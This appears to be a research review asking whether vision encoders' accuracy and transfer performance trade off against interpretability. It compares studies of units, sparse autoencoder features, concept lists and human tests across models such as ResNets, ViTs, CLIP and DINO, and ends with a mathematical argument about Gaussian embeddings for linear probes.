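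In a wider comparison of ImageNet models, Dreyer and colleagues checked how closely neurons matched written descriptions of what each class should look like, such as curved horns for an ox. More accurate models with more neurons per layer matched better. Width could explain part of this, since wider layers need less superposition. A model that matched better could still use misleading features. In all 26 classes the researchers examined in the more accurate ResNet-50, some relevant neurons responded to backgrounds or other misleading cues, such as snow for shovels.

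### Transformers do not fit a single pattern

The relationship between accuracy and interpretability is weaker across architectures. On the bird photographs, ViT-B was almost eight points more accurate than ResNet-152, but its IIS was slightly lower (0.764 compared with 0.780). Shen and colleagues conclude that architecture affects interpretability separately from accuracy. A ViT-B trained with CLIP had higher accuracy and a higher IIS than the standard ViT-B, so the two did rise together when the architecture stayed the same.

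Dreyer and colleagues found that neurons in ViTs were less clear than those in ResNets. They point to the activation function, the nonlinear step a network applies to each unit. ResNets use one that sets negative values to zero, which makes it easier to link a strong activation to one specific pattern. ViTs often use other functions, which may let several features share a neuron.

Laina and colleagues found the opposite for whole representations. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a ViT raised DINO's interpretability from 68.7 to 81.5, although linear-probe accuracy rose by only about three points. The two results are compatible because a network can group images in ways that make sense to people even if its individual neurons are hard to read.

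The training objective also matters within one architecture. Yang and Wang compared two versions of the small transformer ViT-S/16, one supervised and one trained without labels using DINO. The DINO version was less accurate (77.0% versus 77.9%) but supported better explanations (a score of 26.6 versus 25.7).

### Training for interpretability

If the two goals support each other, training for interpretability should also raise accuracy. Shen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four ImageNet models with two losses, the usual classification loss and the loss of a second classifier that received only a sparse projection of the representation. Accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.4% for ResNet-50 and by between 0.2 and 0.5 points for the other three. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 was also a better starting point for outlining objects and surfaces, with an overlap score of 42.4, up from 40.6.

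These gains are weak evidence that readable representations are more accurate. To save time, the researchers replaced the concept library with 200 directions that the network learned, which didn't have to mean anything to a person. The IIS of ResNet-50, measured with real concepts, rose only from 0.953 to 0.958. In a shorter run, accuracy reached 77.1% when the second classifier ignored the weakest tenth of the directions and 76.6% when it used them all. About two-thirds of the improvement appeared without any sparsity, and some of it may have come from more training.

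In their version of the experiment, Yang and Wang used attributes that people can name. They fine-tuned networks to give similar representations to images with similar attribute trees. ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.5% on ImageNet, but from 24.1% to 31.4% on sketches of the same classes. The explanations also improved in a separate test on CIFAR-100. This is better support for the idea that human concepts help a network handle unfamiliar images. However, the original networks used for comparison had no extra training. Fine-tuning another copy for as long with shuffled attribute trees would show how much of the gain depends on what the attributes mean.

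## The view that transfer says little about interpretability

A linear probe can do equally well whether or not an encoder mixes properties across its units, so a transfer score may be very weak evidence of how readable the encoder is. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) argue that researchers cannot infer whether people will understand a model and have to measure it. The main evidence for this view comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, in which 377 people tried to understand features from six vision transformers. Their success was not significantly correlated with the models' performance. But with only six models, the experiment could easily have missed a real relationship.

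### Nine models from GoogLeNet to CLIP

An earlier human study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger models and datasets had made units easier to read. They might have, because larger models have more units and so may need less superposition, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters (adjustable numbers), to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were trained on 400 million captioned images.

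The researchers used Borowski and colleagues' test, in which participants see example images for a unit and then choose which of two new images activates it more. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, although the models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. Most of the differences between models were not statistically significant, and no model did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. In another version of the test, the examples were synthetic images optimized to activate the unit. Participants did worse with these, and their scores tended to be lower for more accurate models.

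A score of 80% also makes the units seem easier to understand than they are. The researchers repeated the test on two of the models with new images that activated the unit less extremely, starting with the 99th percentile instead of the very top, and participants' accuracy dropped sharply. The models may therefore differ in ways that the easier test does not detect.

### A flaw in the forced-choice test

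Participants can sometimes find the right answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weak examples all show corn and one of the two new images shows corn, the other must be the answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested how much this matters for two of the nine models by replacing the strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Without elimination, participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

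In the nine-model study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the ranking. But the two models tie if their gains are measured as a share of the points available above baseline. ResNet-50 gained 23 of 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained about 26 of 46, or about 57% each.

The Machine Interpretability Score also uses weak examples, so some of the differences in score among 835 models could have the same cause. The control experiment covered only two models, which is too few to estimate how large the effect would be.

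### Pointing at a feature and describing it

The new experiment avoids the problem by not offering a second image to eliminate. It also tests SAE features instead of units, because superposition can make units hard to read, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues point out in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026). For each encoder, the researchers trained an SAE on the last layer's representations of image patches. The SAE represented each patch with 38 features from a dictionary of 7,680, or 3,840 for the smallest encoder.

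To choose features for the test, the researchers picked one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. They trained a linear probe on each encoder and took the three features that contributed most to the probe's prediction for each photograph, which gave 1,677 trials per encoder. Some features came up more than once, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for the larger supervised encoder.

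In each trial, the participant saw a synthetic image that activated the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and a heatmap of each photograph showing where the feature was active. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. The participant then did one of two tasks.

The first task was to click on the place in a new photograph where the feature should be active. The score, called localizability, depends on how the heatmap's value at that point ranks among all the pixels. If p is the share of pixels with values up to the clicked one, and m is the share with values up to the heatmap's average, the score is:

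s = 0.5 · p/m if p < m, and s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest pixel scores 1. The share of pixels below average, m, can be 0.8 when a feature is active in only a small region. A click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the image then scores 0.875. The first version of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* states that random clicks score 0.5 on average, but this is true only if m is 0.5. With m at 0.8, they average 0.35. The formula therefore gives lower scores to equally well-placed clicks when a feature is active in a small region.

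In the second task, people described the feature in a short text and rated their confidence. The researchers used CLIP to measure plausibility, the similarity between a description and the relevant parts of the nine photographs. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.19. They used a language model to measure agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The results below are medians, mostly from the 13,400 responses that the researchers analyzed across the two tasks. The accuracies come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the clicking task. Localizability is on a scale from 0 to 100.

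| Encoder | Learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labels | 78.9% | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | labels | 78.2% | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | captions | 78.2% | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 83.9% | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | captions | 80.0% | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 84.0% | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

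The supervised ViT-B scored higher on all three measures than the four similarly sized encoders trained on captions or on images alone. The researchers suggest that broad pretraining may produce "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people.

The size of the gap depends partly on the heatmap method. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised encoder, ViT-S, fell below both CLIP and DINOv3. Plausibility depends less on the choice of scoring model. When the researchers replaced CLIP as the scoring model with each of six other image-text models, ViT-B still scored higher than the four encoders of similar size.

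Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the features. They were most confident about DINOv2 (3.68 out of 5 on average), although it had the lowest localizability and agreement. An auditor who asked people only whether a model's features made sense might therefore choose the wrong model.

Automatic measures can also disagree about supervised encoders. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features from a standard ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using three kinds of SAE and three datasets. The ViT came first in all nine combinations on a measure of similarity between the images that activate a feature. It came last in six of the nine on a measure of how well a language model can predict where a feature will be active, using an explanation the model wrote from image captions.

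### Six models cannot rule out a conflict

The *Capability ≠ Interpretability* team compared these scores with performance on three tasks. These were classifying ImageNet photographs, segmentation (outlining the objects and surfaces in a scene) and grouping (deciding which patches belong to the same object). None of the nine correlations was statistically significant:

| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
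|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

The researchers conclude that performance and interpretability are largely independent. Some pairs of encoders fit this conclusion well. DINOv2 and DINOv3 differ by only 0.1 points in accuracy but by 8.6 in localizability, and CLIP and the supervised ViT-B differ by 0.7 and 6.3 points on the same measures. In either pair, a developer could not have used accuracy to predict which encoder people would understand better.

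However, accuracy could be a poor guide to individual models and still be related to interpretability on average. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or moderately positive. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.5.

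All six correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, but they are not independent, because they come from the same six models and the three interpretability measures are closely correlated. They are still more consistent with a moderate conflict than with no relationship. The correlation of −0.48 is also close to the −0.54 that Zimmermann and colleagues found between accuracy and unit readability across 835 models. The two studies measured different things, but the smaller one gives little reason to doubt the correlation in the larger one.

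The result also depends on the correlation formula. The paper describes its figures as rank correlations, but the published scores give −0.48 only with the Pearson formula. The rank correlation between accuracy and localizability is −0.75, which is still not significant. It would be −0.55 if CLIP and DINOv3, whose localizability differs by 0.1 points, swapped places in the localizability ranking.

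### Locality and human categories

Two other properties were more closely related to interpretability. The first is locality, which is how far a feature's activation is confined to a small region of the image. A feature that is active only on a dog's ear gives people something definite to point at. If it is active across half the image, they have to guess what the different parts have in common. The researchers measured locality with a formula applied to the n pixel values x of a heatmap:

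H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

For a heatmap with four pixels, H is 0 when the values are (1, 1, 1, 1), about 0.59 when they are (1, 1, 0, 0) and 1 when they are (1, 0, 0, 0). Across the six encoders, H had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The scoring formula does not easily explain the correlation with localizability, because it penalizes features with a small active region more heavily. DINOv3 also fits the pattern. Its training protects local structure, and its features are more readable than DINOv2's at the same accuracy.

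The formula ignores where the active pixels are, so two pixels at opposite corners give the same value as two neighbors. The researchers therefore also measured how much each heatmap could be compressed, since heatmaps compress more when their active pixels form a few groups. More interpretable encoders tended to have more compressible heatmaps, but only the correlation with agreement was significant.

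Older evidence also counts against locality as a general explanation. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested whether units with more sharply localized activations were easier to read than other units in the same convolutional network, and found correlations from −0.24 to 0.14. It studied single units and measured locality differently, so both findings could be right. But if locality itself helps people, it should matter within a model as well as between models. The six encoders may differ in something else that accompanies locality.

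The second property is agreement with people about broad categories. To measure it, researchers show people three images, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, and ask which is the odd one out. They check how often the encoder's representations yield the same answer. In one dataset, the correlations between this agreement and the three interpretability measures were 0.84 or 0.85. In a second dataset, they were between 0.60 and 0.71 and not significant. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as between butterfly species, showed no clear relationship with interpretability. This fits the argument that a model organized around human categories is easier to read, although such a model need not be more accurate.

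With so few encoders, it is hard to say that broad categories predict interpretability better than accuracy does. The correlation between broad categories and localizability falls from 0.84 to 0.77 when computed on ranks, almost the same strength as the −0.75 for accuracy. The paper also reports 33 correlations between model properties and interpretability measures, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility remains significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

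### Features chosen for ImageNet

The choice of features may have favored the supervised encoders. Participants saw the features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet classes, and the supervised encoders had trained on those labels. Their most important features may respond to the main object in a photograph, which is easy to point at and name. The other encoders learned more general representations, and their features for text, depth or scene layout may have had little chance of being selected. Choosing features this way makes sense for auditing an ImageNet classifier, because an examiner would want to see what drives its decisions, but it is less suitable for judging a general-purpose encoder as a whole.

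The SAEs could have had a similar effect. They captured about 72% of the variation in the representations of the two supervised encoders, compared with 80% for DINOv2 and 90% for SigLIP, so more of the supervised encoders' representations went untested, and the untested part may be harder to read. This cannot explain every difference, because the SAEs captured almost the same share for ViT-S and ViT-B, whose localizability differed by 5.7 points.

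A related experiment shows that an encoder can score as high as ViT-B without training on ImageNet labels, although the labels could still give an encoder an advantage. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, compared DINOv2 with a version fine-tuned to match people's judgments of which images look alike. They chose the features in the same way and used the same clicking task, with 119 participants. The original scored 71.2 and the fine-tuned version 86.8. The fine-tuned version's features were also active in smaller regions, which supports the idea that locality helps. DINOv3 scored 78.1, which was not significantly different from the original DINOv2's score.

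This fine-tuning used judgments about fine visual similarity, which had not predicted interpretability across the six encoders. Correlations between a few finished models, including correlations with accuracy, are therefore a weak guide to what will happen when developers change how a model trains. In this experiment, ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77% as the features became easier to locate.

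Transfer to other tasks can improve despite that fall. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning encoders on human similarity judgments improved them on many other tasks, including depth estimation and counting objects. A developer would conclude that transfer conflicts with interpretability if they measured transfer by ImageNet accuracy, but could conclude that the two rise together if they measured it by depth estimation.

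## Why the studies disagree

The studies behind the three views use the same words for different measurements. "Performance" often means accuracy on ImageNet, which many of the models had trained on, and only sometimes accuracy on new tasks. "Interpretability" can mean how readable single units are, how readable SAE features are, or how much accuracy a classifier keeps when it has to work from a list of concepts. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so results that seem to conflict may all be correct.

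### ImageNet accuracy and transfer

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, using eight networks for each. The usual loss for classification is softmax cross-entropy. Seven of the eight alternatives gave significantly higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear probes on eight other datasets. On most of these, the usual loss did best, although its ImageNet accuracy was the lowest of all. The table shows six of the losses and three of the datasets:

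| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars | Food | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 74.6% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 72.7% | 92.9% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 73.4% | 92.5% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 72.6% | 92.6% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 62.0% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 39.8% | 84.7% |

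Label smoothing moves the target probabilities slightly away from 1 and 0. The sigmoid loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Dropout sets random units to zero during training. Cosine softmax scores each class only by the angle between its weight vector and the representation.

Class separation measures how tightly a network packs the images of each class together:

R² = 1 − d(within) / d(total)

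Here d(within) is the average cosine distance between two images of the same class, and d(total) is the average distance between any two images. If these are 0.3 and 0.6, R² is 0.5. Across the losses, class separation had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average transfer. A network that gives all sports cars nearly the same representation can recognize a sports car reliably, but it has lost the differences between car models needed to classify images in the Cars dataset. *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations* (2021) found more variation within classes in contrastive encoders than in supervised ones, and suggests this as one reason contrastive encoders transfer better.

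In a more controlled test, Kornblith and colleagues changed only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. At a higher temperature, confident predictions require larger differences in angle, so training pushes the classes further apart. Networks trained at temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08 had the same ImageNet accuracy, 77.6%, but the first scored 45.1% on Cars and the second 25.7%. The researchers describe such networks as overfitted to the training classes, not the training images. This fits the results on Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes and most of the alternative losses did no harm.

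These results affect how much the correlation of −0.54 across 835 models can say about transfer, because Zimmermann and colleagues calculated it with ImageNet accuracy. Let r be the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and transfer across the same models. The correlation between readability and transfer must then lie in this range:

−0.54r ± √((1 − 0.54²)(1 − r²))

If r is 0.7, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.98 to 0.22. It is certain to be negative only if r is above about 0.84. Earlier research found that better ImageNet models tend to transfer better, so r is probably positive, but differences in loss or dropout among the models would reduce it.

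In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ImageNet was the training task for the two supervised encoders and a new task for the other four. This gave an accuracy advantage to the supervised ViT-B, which was also the most readable encoder. Transfer may therefore be more negatively related to readability than the study's classification results suggest. Readability's correlations with segmentation were somewhat more negative, although those with grouping were close to zero. Shen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also testing frozen encoders on other datasets, but these include birds and everyday objects that overlap with ImageNet's classes.

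With dropout, the choice of performance measure could reverse a study's conclusion. Dreyer and colleagues found that dropout made neurons clearer. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiment, it raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered transfer on seven of the eight datasets. If both effects occur in the same network, clearer neurons would accompany higher ImageNet accuracy but worse transfer.

The choice of layer also matters. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained with different losses had similar representations until about the last third of the network. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* and Shen and colleagues tested final representations, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units from many layers. A new objective could therefore make the final layer much easier or harder to read while barely changing the average across layers. Fine-tuning the whole network also changes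 the last layers, and it removed most of the differences in transfer, leaving the best loss only 0.2 points ahead of softmax on average.

In the last layers of the softmax networks, 92.8% of units had a nonzero value for a typical image, compared with less than 25% for cosine softmax and squared error. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people understand it, so units that are active less often aren't necessarily easier to read.

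### Rotating a representation

Even with performance held exactly constant, a unit-based score can change dramatically. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, showed this with a method that compares each unit with 1,197 concepts, from colors to objects and scenes. It uses Broden, a collection of images with labels for these concepts, mostly at the level of individual pixels. For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

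1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations, and mark the regions above it.
2. For each concept, divide the area that the marked regions share with the concept by the area that either of them covers. If a unit marks 200 pixels, dogs cover 300 and the overlap is 100, the result is 100/400, or 0.25.
3. If the best result is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of that concept.

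A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. Bau and colleagues measured this for the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early vision network they had trained to recognize places. When they applied a random rotation to the layer's representation, the number of concepts detected fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls. The rest of the network, like a linear probe, could adjust to the rotation and give exactly the same answers.

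In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also checked whether a network could learn from a rotated representation. They retrained the later layers of an AlexNet from scratch, once on the original representation and once on a rotated copy. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original and 51.7% with the copy.

The experiment shows that training had aligned many concepts with single units, since rotating a random arrangement would not have reduced the alignment. But the network's accuracy did not depend on this alignment, so a change in training could remove it without much effect on accuracy. Batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, may be such a change. It raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% and considerably reduced the number of concepts detected. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalization lets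 training rotate the representation more easily.

Rotation should not affect SAE features, just as it does not affect the IIS. If h becomes Qh, the SAE can replace its dictionary D with QD and keep the same list of numbers a. The error stays the same because ‖Qh − QDa‖ = ‖h − Da‖. An objective that only rotated the representation would therefore look harmful in a study of units but not in a study of SAE features or concept lists.

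Bau and colleagues' paper contains some support for each of the three views. The batch normalization result fits a conflict, and the rotation result fits the view that the two are unrelated. Consistent with the third view, networks with more object detectors did better when a linear classifier used their representations for a new task, recognizing human actions. However, the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so this relationship may come mainly from the difference between the groups.

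Two unit-based scores can also disagree. Zhou and colleagues ranked five architectures by the number of concepts detected, and GoogLeNet came fourth, ahead of only AlexNet. On the Machine Interpretability Score, GoogLeNet came first among 835 models. One reason may be that a count favors networks with more units, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, while the Machine Interpretability Score is an average. Superposition also affects some models more than others, so a comparison of units may partly measure how many features share each unit.

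### Supervised and self-supervised networks in earlier studies

Bau and colleagues compared AlexNets trained with and without labels. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and the network with the most detectors overall was trained on labelled images of places. A network trained to color black-and-white photographs developed almost no color detectors, presumably because its input had no color.

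Dai, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *UniMoCo*, got a different result with a newer method. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a contrastive loss that can also treat images with the same label as matching pairs. The networks received labels for 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the images. The number of different concepts detected showed no clear trend and was highest at 10%. The total number of detectors, meaning all units that match a concept, rose with the share of labels. But even the network without labels had more detectors than a ResNet-50 trained on all the labels with the usual supervised loss.

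The network trained without labels was less accurate on ImageNet than the supervised one (71.1% compared with 76.5%), but after fine-tuning it was better at finding objects in photographs (average precision of 57.4 compared with 53.5). It also had more detectors, so someone comparing the two networks would associate more detectors with worse performance if they measured ImageNet accuracy, but with better performance if they measured object detection.

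The two studies probably got different results because they used different training methods and architectures. Both are now mostly of historical interest, since their networks are much older than encoders such as DINOv3. Dai and colleagues also doubted the measure. It assigns each unit only its best-matching concept, so it can miss other concepts the unit detects.

### What a concept list leaves out

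A concept list can show how well a model represents the concepts on it, but an examiner most needs to find the ones nobody thought to list. Zhou and colleagues point out that their method misses units for concepts absent from Broden, such as the corner of a room, and concepts that several units represent jointly. Adding unreadable units to a network also does not lower its concept count. When Zhou and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, the count rose considerably with little change in accuracy. Widening it further, to 2,048 units, gave an examiner 1,280 more units to understand but did not significantly raise the count. Some of these extra units may repeat concepts on the list, while others may respond to something else.

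The IIS can rise even while unlisted content grows. Suppose a representation has two perpendicular parts, one for the listed concepts and one for everything else, and only the listed part helps identify the class. A classifier on the full representation and a classifier on the concept scores can then both ignore the unlisted part, so their accuracies, and therefore the IIS, are the same whether that part makes up a tenth of the representation or nine-tenths. If a new objective made the listed part slightly clearer and the unlisted part much larger, the IIS would go up.

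Shen and colleagues' text library for the bird photographs has 370 phrases. A list like this covers what a knowledgeable person might expect to matter for identifying birds, so it is unlikely to include a photographer's watermark.

A concept score can also contain information about things other than its concept. If the direction for blur is not perpendicular to the one for feathers, an image's feather score will change with blur, and a classifier can use this. The classifier then stays accurate on concept scores partly because they contain information about things not on the concept list. Tightly clustered classes could also raise the IIS, because a few concepts are enough to tell well-separated clusters apart. Judging by the evidence on class separation, this tightness would lower transfer to new classes.

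Laina and colleagues' reverse probe is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses an image's labels to predict where its representation lies. Content missing from the labels lowers the score if it affects how the images cluster. An SAE can reveal such content directly, since its dictionary comes from the model's own activations, but it misses any part of those activations that it fails to reconstruct. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) also describes shortcuts that can inflate automatic scores for explanations of SAE features.

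Features may also score high on interpretability for reasons other than training. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), directions found by clustering a network's activity were more interpretable than single neurons even before training. Training mainly changed what the features represented, from simple properties such as color to the categories in the labels.

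### One encoder with three different scores

A hypothetical encoder has 1,024 units and recognizes 1,000 kinds of object. Each kind has its own pattern of +1s and −1s across all the units, and any two patterns are perpendicular. With four units, for example, three such patterns would be (1, 1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1). Every image shows one object, and the encoder represents the image as that object's pattern, scaled slightly up or down depending on how clearly the object appears. A linear probe can identify every object perfectly.

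An examiner who looks at single units will learn almost nothing. Each unit is positive for about 500 kinds of object, so its nine strongest examples might show a trumpet, a heron, a bus and six other unrelated things. In Borowski and colleagues' test, a participant would have to guess unless one of the two new images happened to show the same kind of object as one of the examples. A match would occur in about 3.5% of trials, so the participant would be right about 52% of the time overall.

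An SAE could learn one dictionary entry for each pattern. Only one entry would then be active for any image, and the nine strongest examples for an entry would all show, say, herons. Participants would almost always choose correctly.

A list of the 1,000 kinds of object would also give an IIS of almost exactly 1. Because the patterns are perpendicular, an image's representation has a dot product of zero with every pattern except the one for the object in the image. A classifier that kept only the strongest concept score would therefore be as accurate as one that used the whole representation.

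Now suppose training adds another perpendicular pattern, for a watermark on some of the photographs. The concept scores and the IIS do not change. If the watermark is common enough, the SAE will probably learn an entry for it, and an examiner could notice the watermark in the images that activate that entry most strongly. An examiner with only the concept list could not find it.

### The same encoder with different probes

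A study can also get different explanations from one encoder by changing how it trains the probe. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, froze several encoders and trained linear probes on them with either the softmax or the sigmoid loss. They then made heatmaps of the evidence for each prediction. To score a heatmap, they placed images of different classes in a grid, asked for the evidence for one class and measured what percentage of the positive evidence fell on the right image. These are the results for ResNet-50 encoders with one heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation:

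| Encoder | Softmax probe | Sigmoid probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52 | 92 |
| MoCo-v2 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |

The probes' accuracy hardly depended on the loss. In three vision transformers, it differed by at most 1.2 points.

Gairola and colleagues' explanation is that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Suppose an image of a cat has the representation (2, 3), where the first number stands for pointed ears and the second for grass. A probe with weights (1, 0) for cats and (−1, 0) for dogs gives scores of 2 and −2. Adding (0, 1) to both weight vectors changes the scores to 5 and 1, but the difference is still 4, so the probabilities are identical. Grass now contributes three of the five points for "cat", and a heatmap would highlight it. In the researchers' demonstration, two probes that were equivalent in this way scored 65.7%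 and 11.9% on the grid test. The sigmoid loss depends on each class score separately, so the same change to the weights would alter the loss.

The encoders in the table keep the same order with both losses, but adding layers to the probe can reverse a ranking. With integrated gradients, another heatmap method, BYOL scored 83 and DINO 70 when the probe was linear. With a three-layer probe, BYOL scored 85 and DINO 89. The researchers conclude that the training of the probe affects explanations more than the pretraining method does.

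These heatmaps explain a classifier's decisions, so they do not directly measure how readable the encoder's features are. However, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* might have selected different SAE features if its probes had been trained differently.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would vary only the training objective. Dai and colleagues came close. They used one architecture and one set of images, varied the share of labels, and tested transfer in several ways, but they measured interpretability only with Network Dissection.

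A fuller version could train one architecture, such as ViT-B, on ImageNet for a fixed number of epochs. The objectives would include supervised, contrastive and self-distillation losses, with and without a loss on individual patches. Varying the temperature of the cosine softmax loss and the share of labels would be especially useful, because researchers can change either one gradually. The experiment would need about 30 settings to avoid the uncertainty of the six-encoder study. Repeated runs of one setting would not count towards the 30, but they would show how much the results vary by chance.

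The researchers would measure transfer with linear probes on frozen representations, using datasets that share no classes with ImageNet as well as tasks that depend on patches. They would record ImageNet accuracy separately. In the same layer of every network, they would then measure:

- how well people understand single units;
- how well people understand SAE features, using SAEs that capture the same share of the variation in each network and features chosen both at random and by importance;
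- how much accuracy survives translation into a concept list;
- how much of the representation the listed concepts explain.

Scoring a rotated copy of each network would be a useful check, since rotation should lower the scores for units and leave the other scores roughly unchanged. Scoring an untrained network would show how high each score can be without learning.

If only the interpretability scores for individual units fell as transfer improved, the likely cause would be rotation or superposition, and auditors could solve much of the problem by training SAEs. If people also found the SAE features harder to understand, better transfer would pose a more serious problem for auditing. If translating the representation into concepts preserved more of the accuracy while the concepts explained less of the representation, the networks would be storing more information that the list of concepts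 does not cover.

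## Whether the best embedding for linear probes mixes up individual factors

Comparisons of finished encoders have not settled how transfer and readability are related, but we can answer part of the question mathematically for one training objective, LeJEPA. Balestriero and LeCun designed it around the isotropic Gaussian, which they found to be the best distribution of embeddings for probes when the developer does not yet know the tasks. This distribution looks the same after any rotation, so the objective neither requires nor prevents mixing unrelated properties, such as an object's position and its color, in one coordinate. If the embeddings are exactly Gaussian, their distribution also gives no information about how to separate these properties.

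### Why probes favor equal spread

The argument for linear probes compares embeddings that contain the same information and have the same total variance, but spread it differently. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates. In an uneven version, their variances are 1.8 and 0.2. In an even version, both are 1. If someone fits a least-squares probe several times, with new random errors in the labels each time, the probe's weights will vary. Their total variance is

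(σ²/n) Σ 1/λₖ

Here σ² is the variance of the errors, n is the number of examples, and the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the embedding's covariance matrix, which are the two variances in this case. The sum is 1/1.8 + 1/0.2 = 5.56 for the uneven embedding and 1 + 1 = 2 for the even one. For a given total variance, equal eigenvalues give the smallest sum.

This lemma concerns the probes' weights. Without a penalty on large weights, the two probes would make identical predictions, because each embedding is an invertible linear transformation of the other. A second lemma covers probes with the usual penalty, where the spread does affect predictions. With a penalty of 0.2 on the same scale as the eigenvalues, a probe loses a share 0.2/(λ + 0.2) of any signal along a direction with variance λ. On the uneven embedding, it loses half of a signal in the weak direction and a tenth of one in the strong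 direction. On the even embedding, it loses a sixth in every direction. Equal spread is therefore the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know the future tasks, but one who knew that they all depended on the strong direction should prefer the uneven embedding.

Linear probes need only equal spread, and many distributions have that. The Gaussian comes in with probes that predict by averaging the labels of nearby examples. If more examples lie on one side of an image than on the other, the crowded side pulls the average towards its own labels. For a nearest-neighbor probe that averages over a small radius, Balestriero and LeCun show that the shape of the distribution affects the squared bias mainly through

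J(p) = ∫ ‖∇ log p(h)‖² p(h) dh

where p is the density of the embeddings. J is large if the density changes steeply around typical embeddings. For a given covariance, J is at least Σ 1/λₖ, and only a Gaussian reaches this minimum. Making the eigenvalues equal then minimizes the sum itself.

The Gaussian's advantage over similar shapes can be small. With two independent coordinates of variance 1, J is 2 for a Gaussian and 2.19 for a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has slightly heavier tails. Unlike the Gaussian, the joint distribution of two independent logistic coordinates changes when it is rotated.

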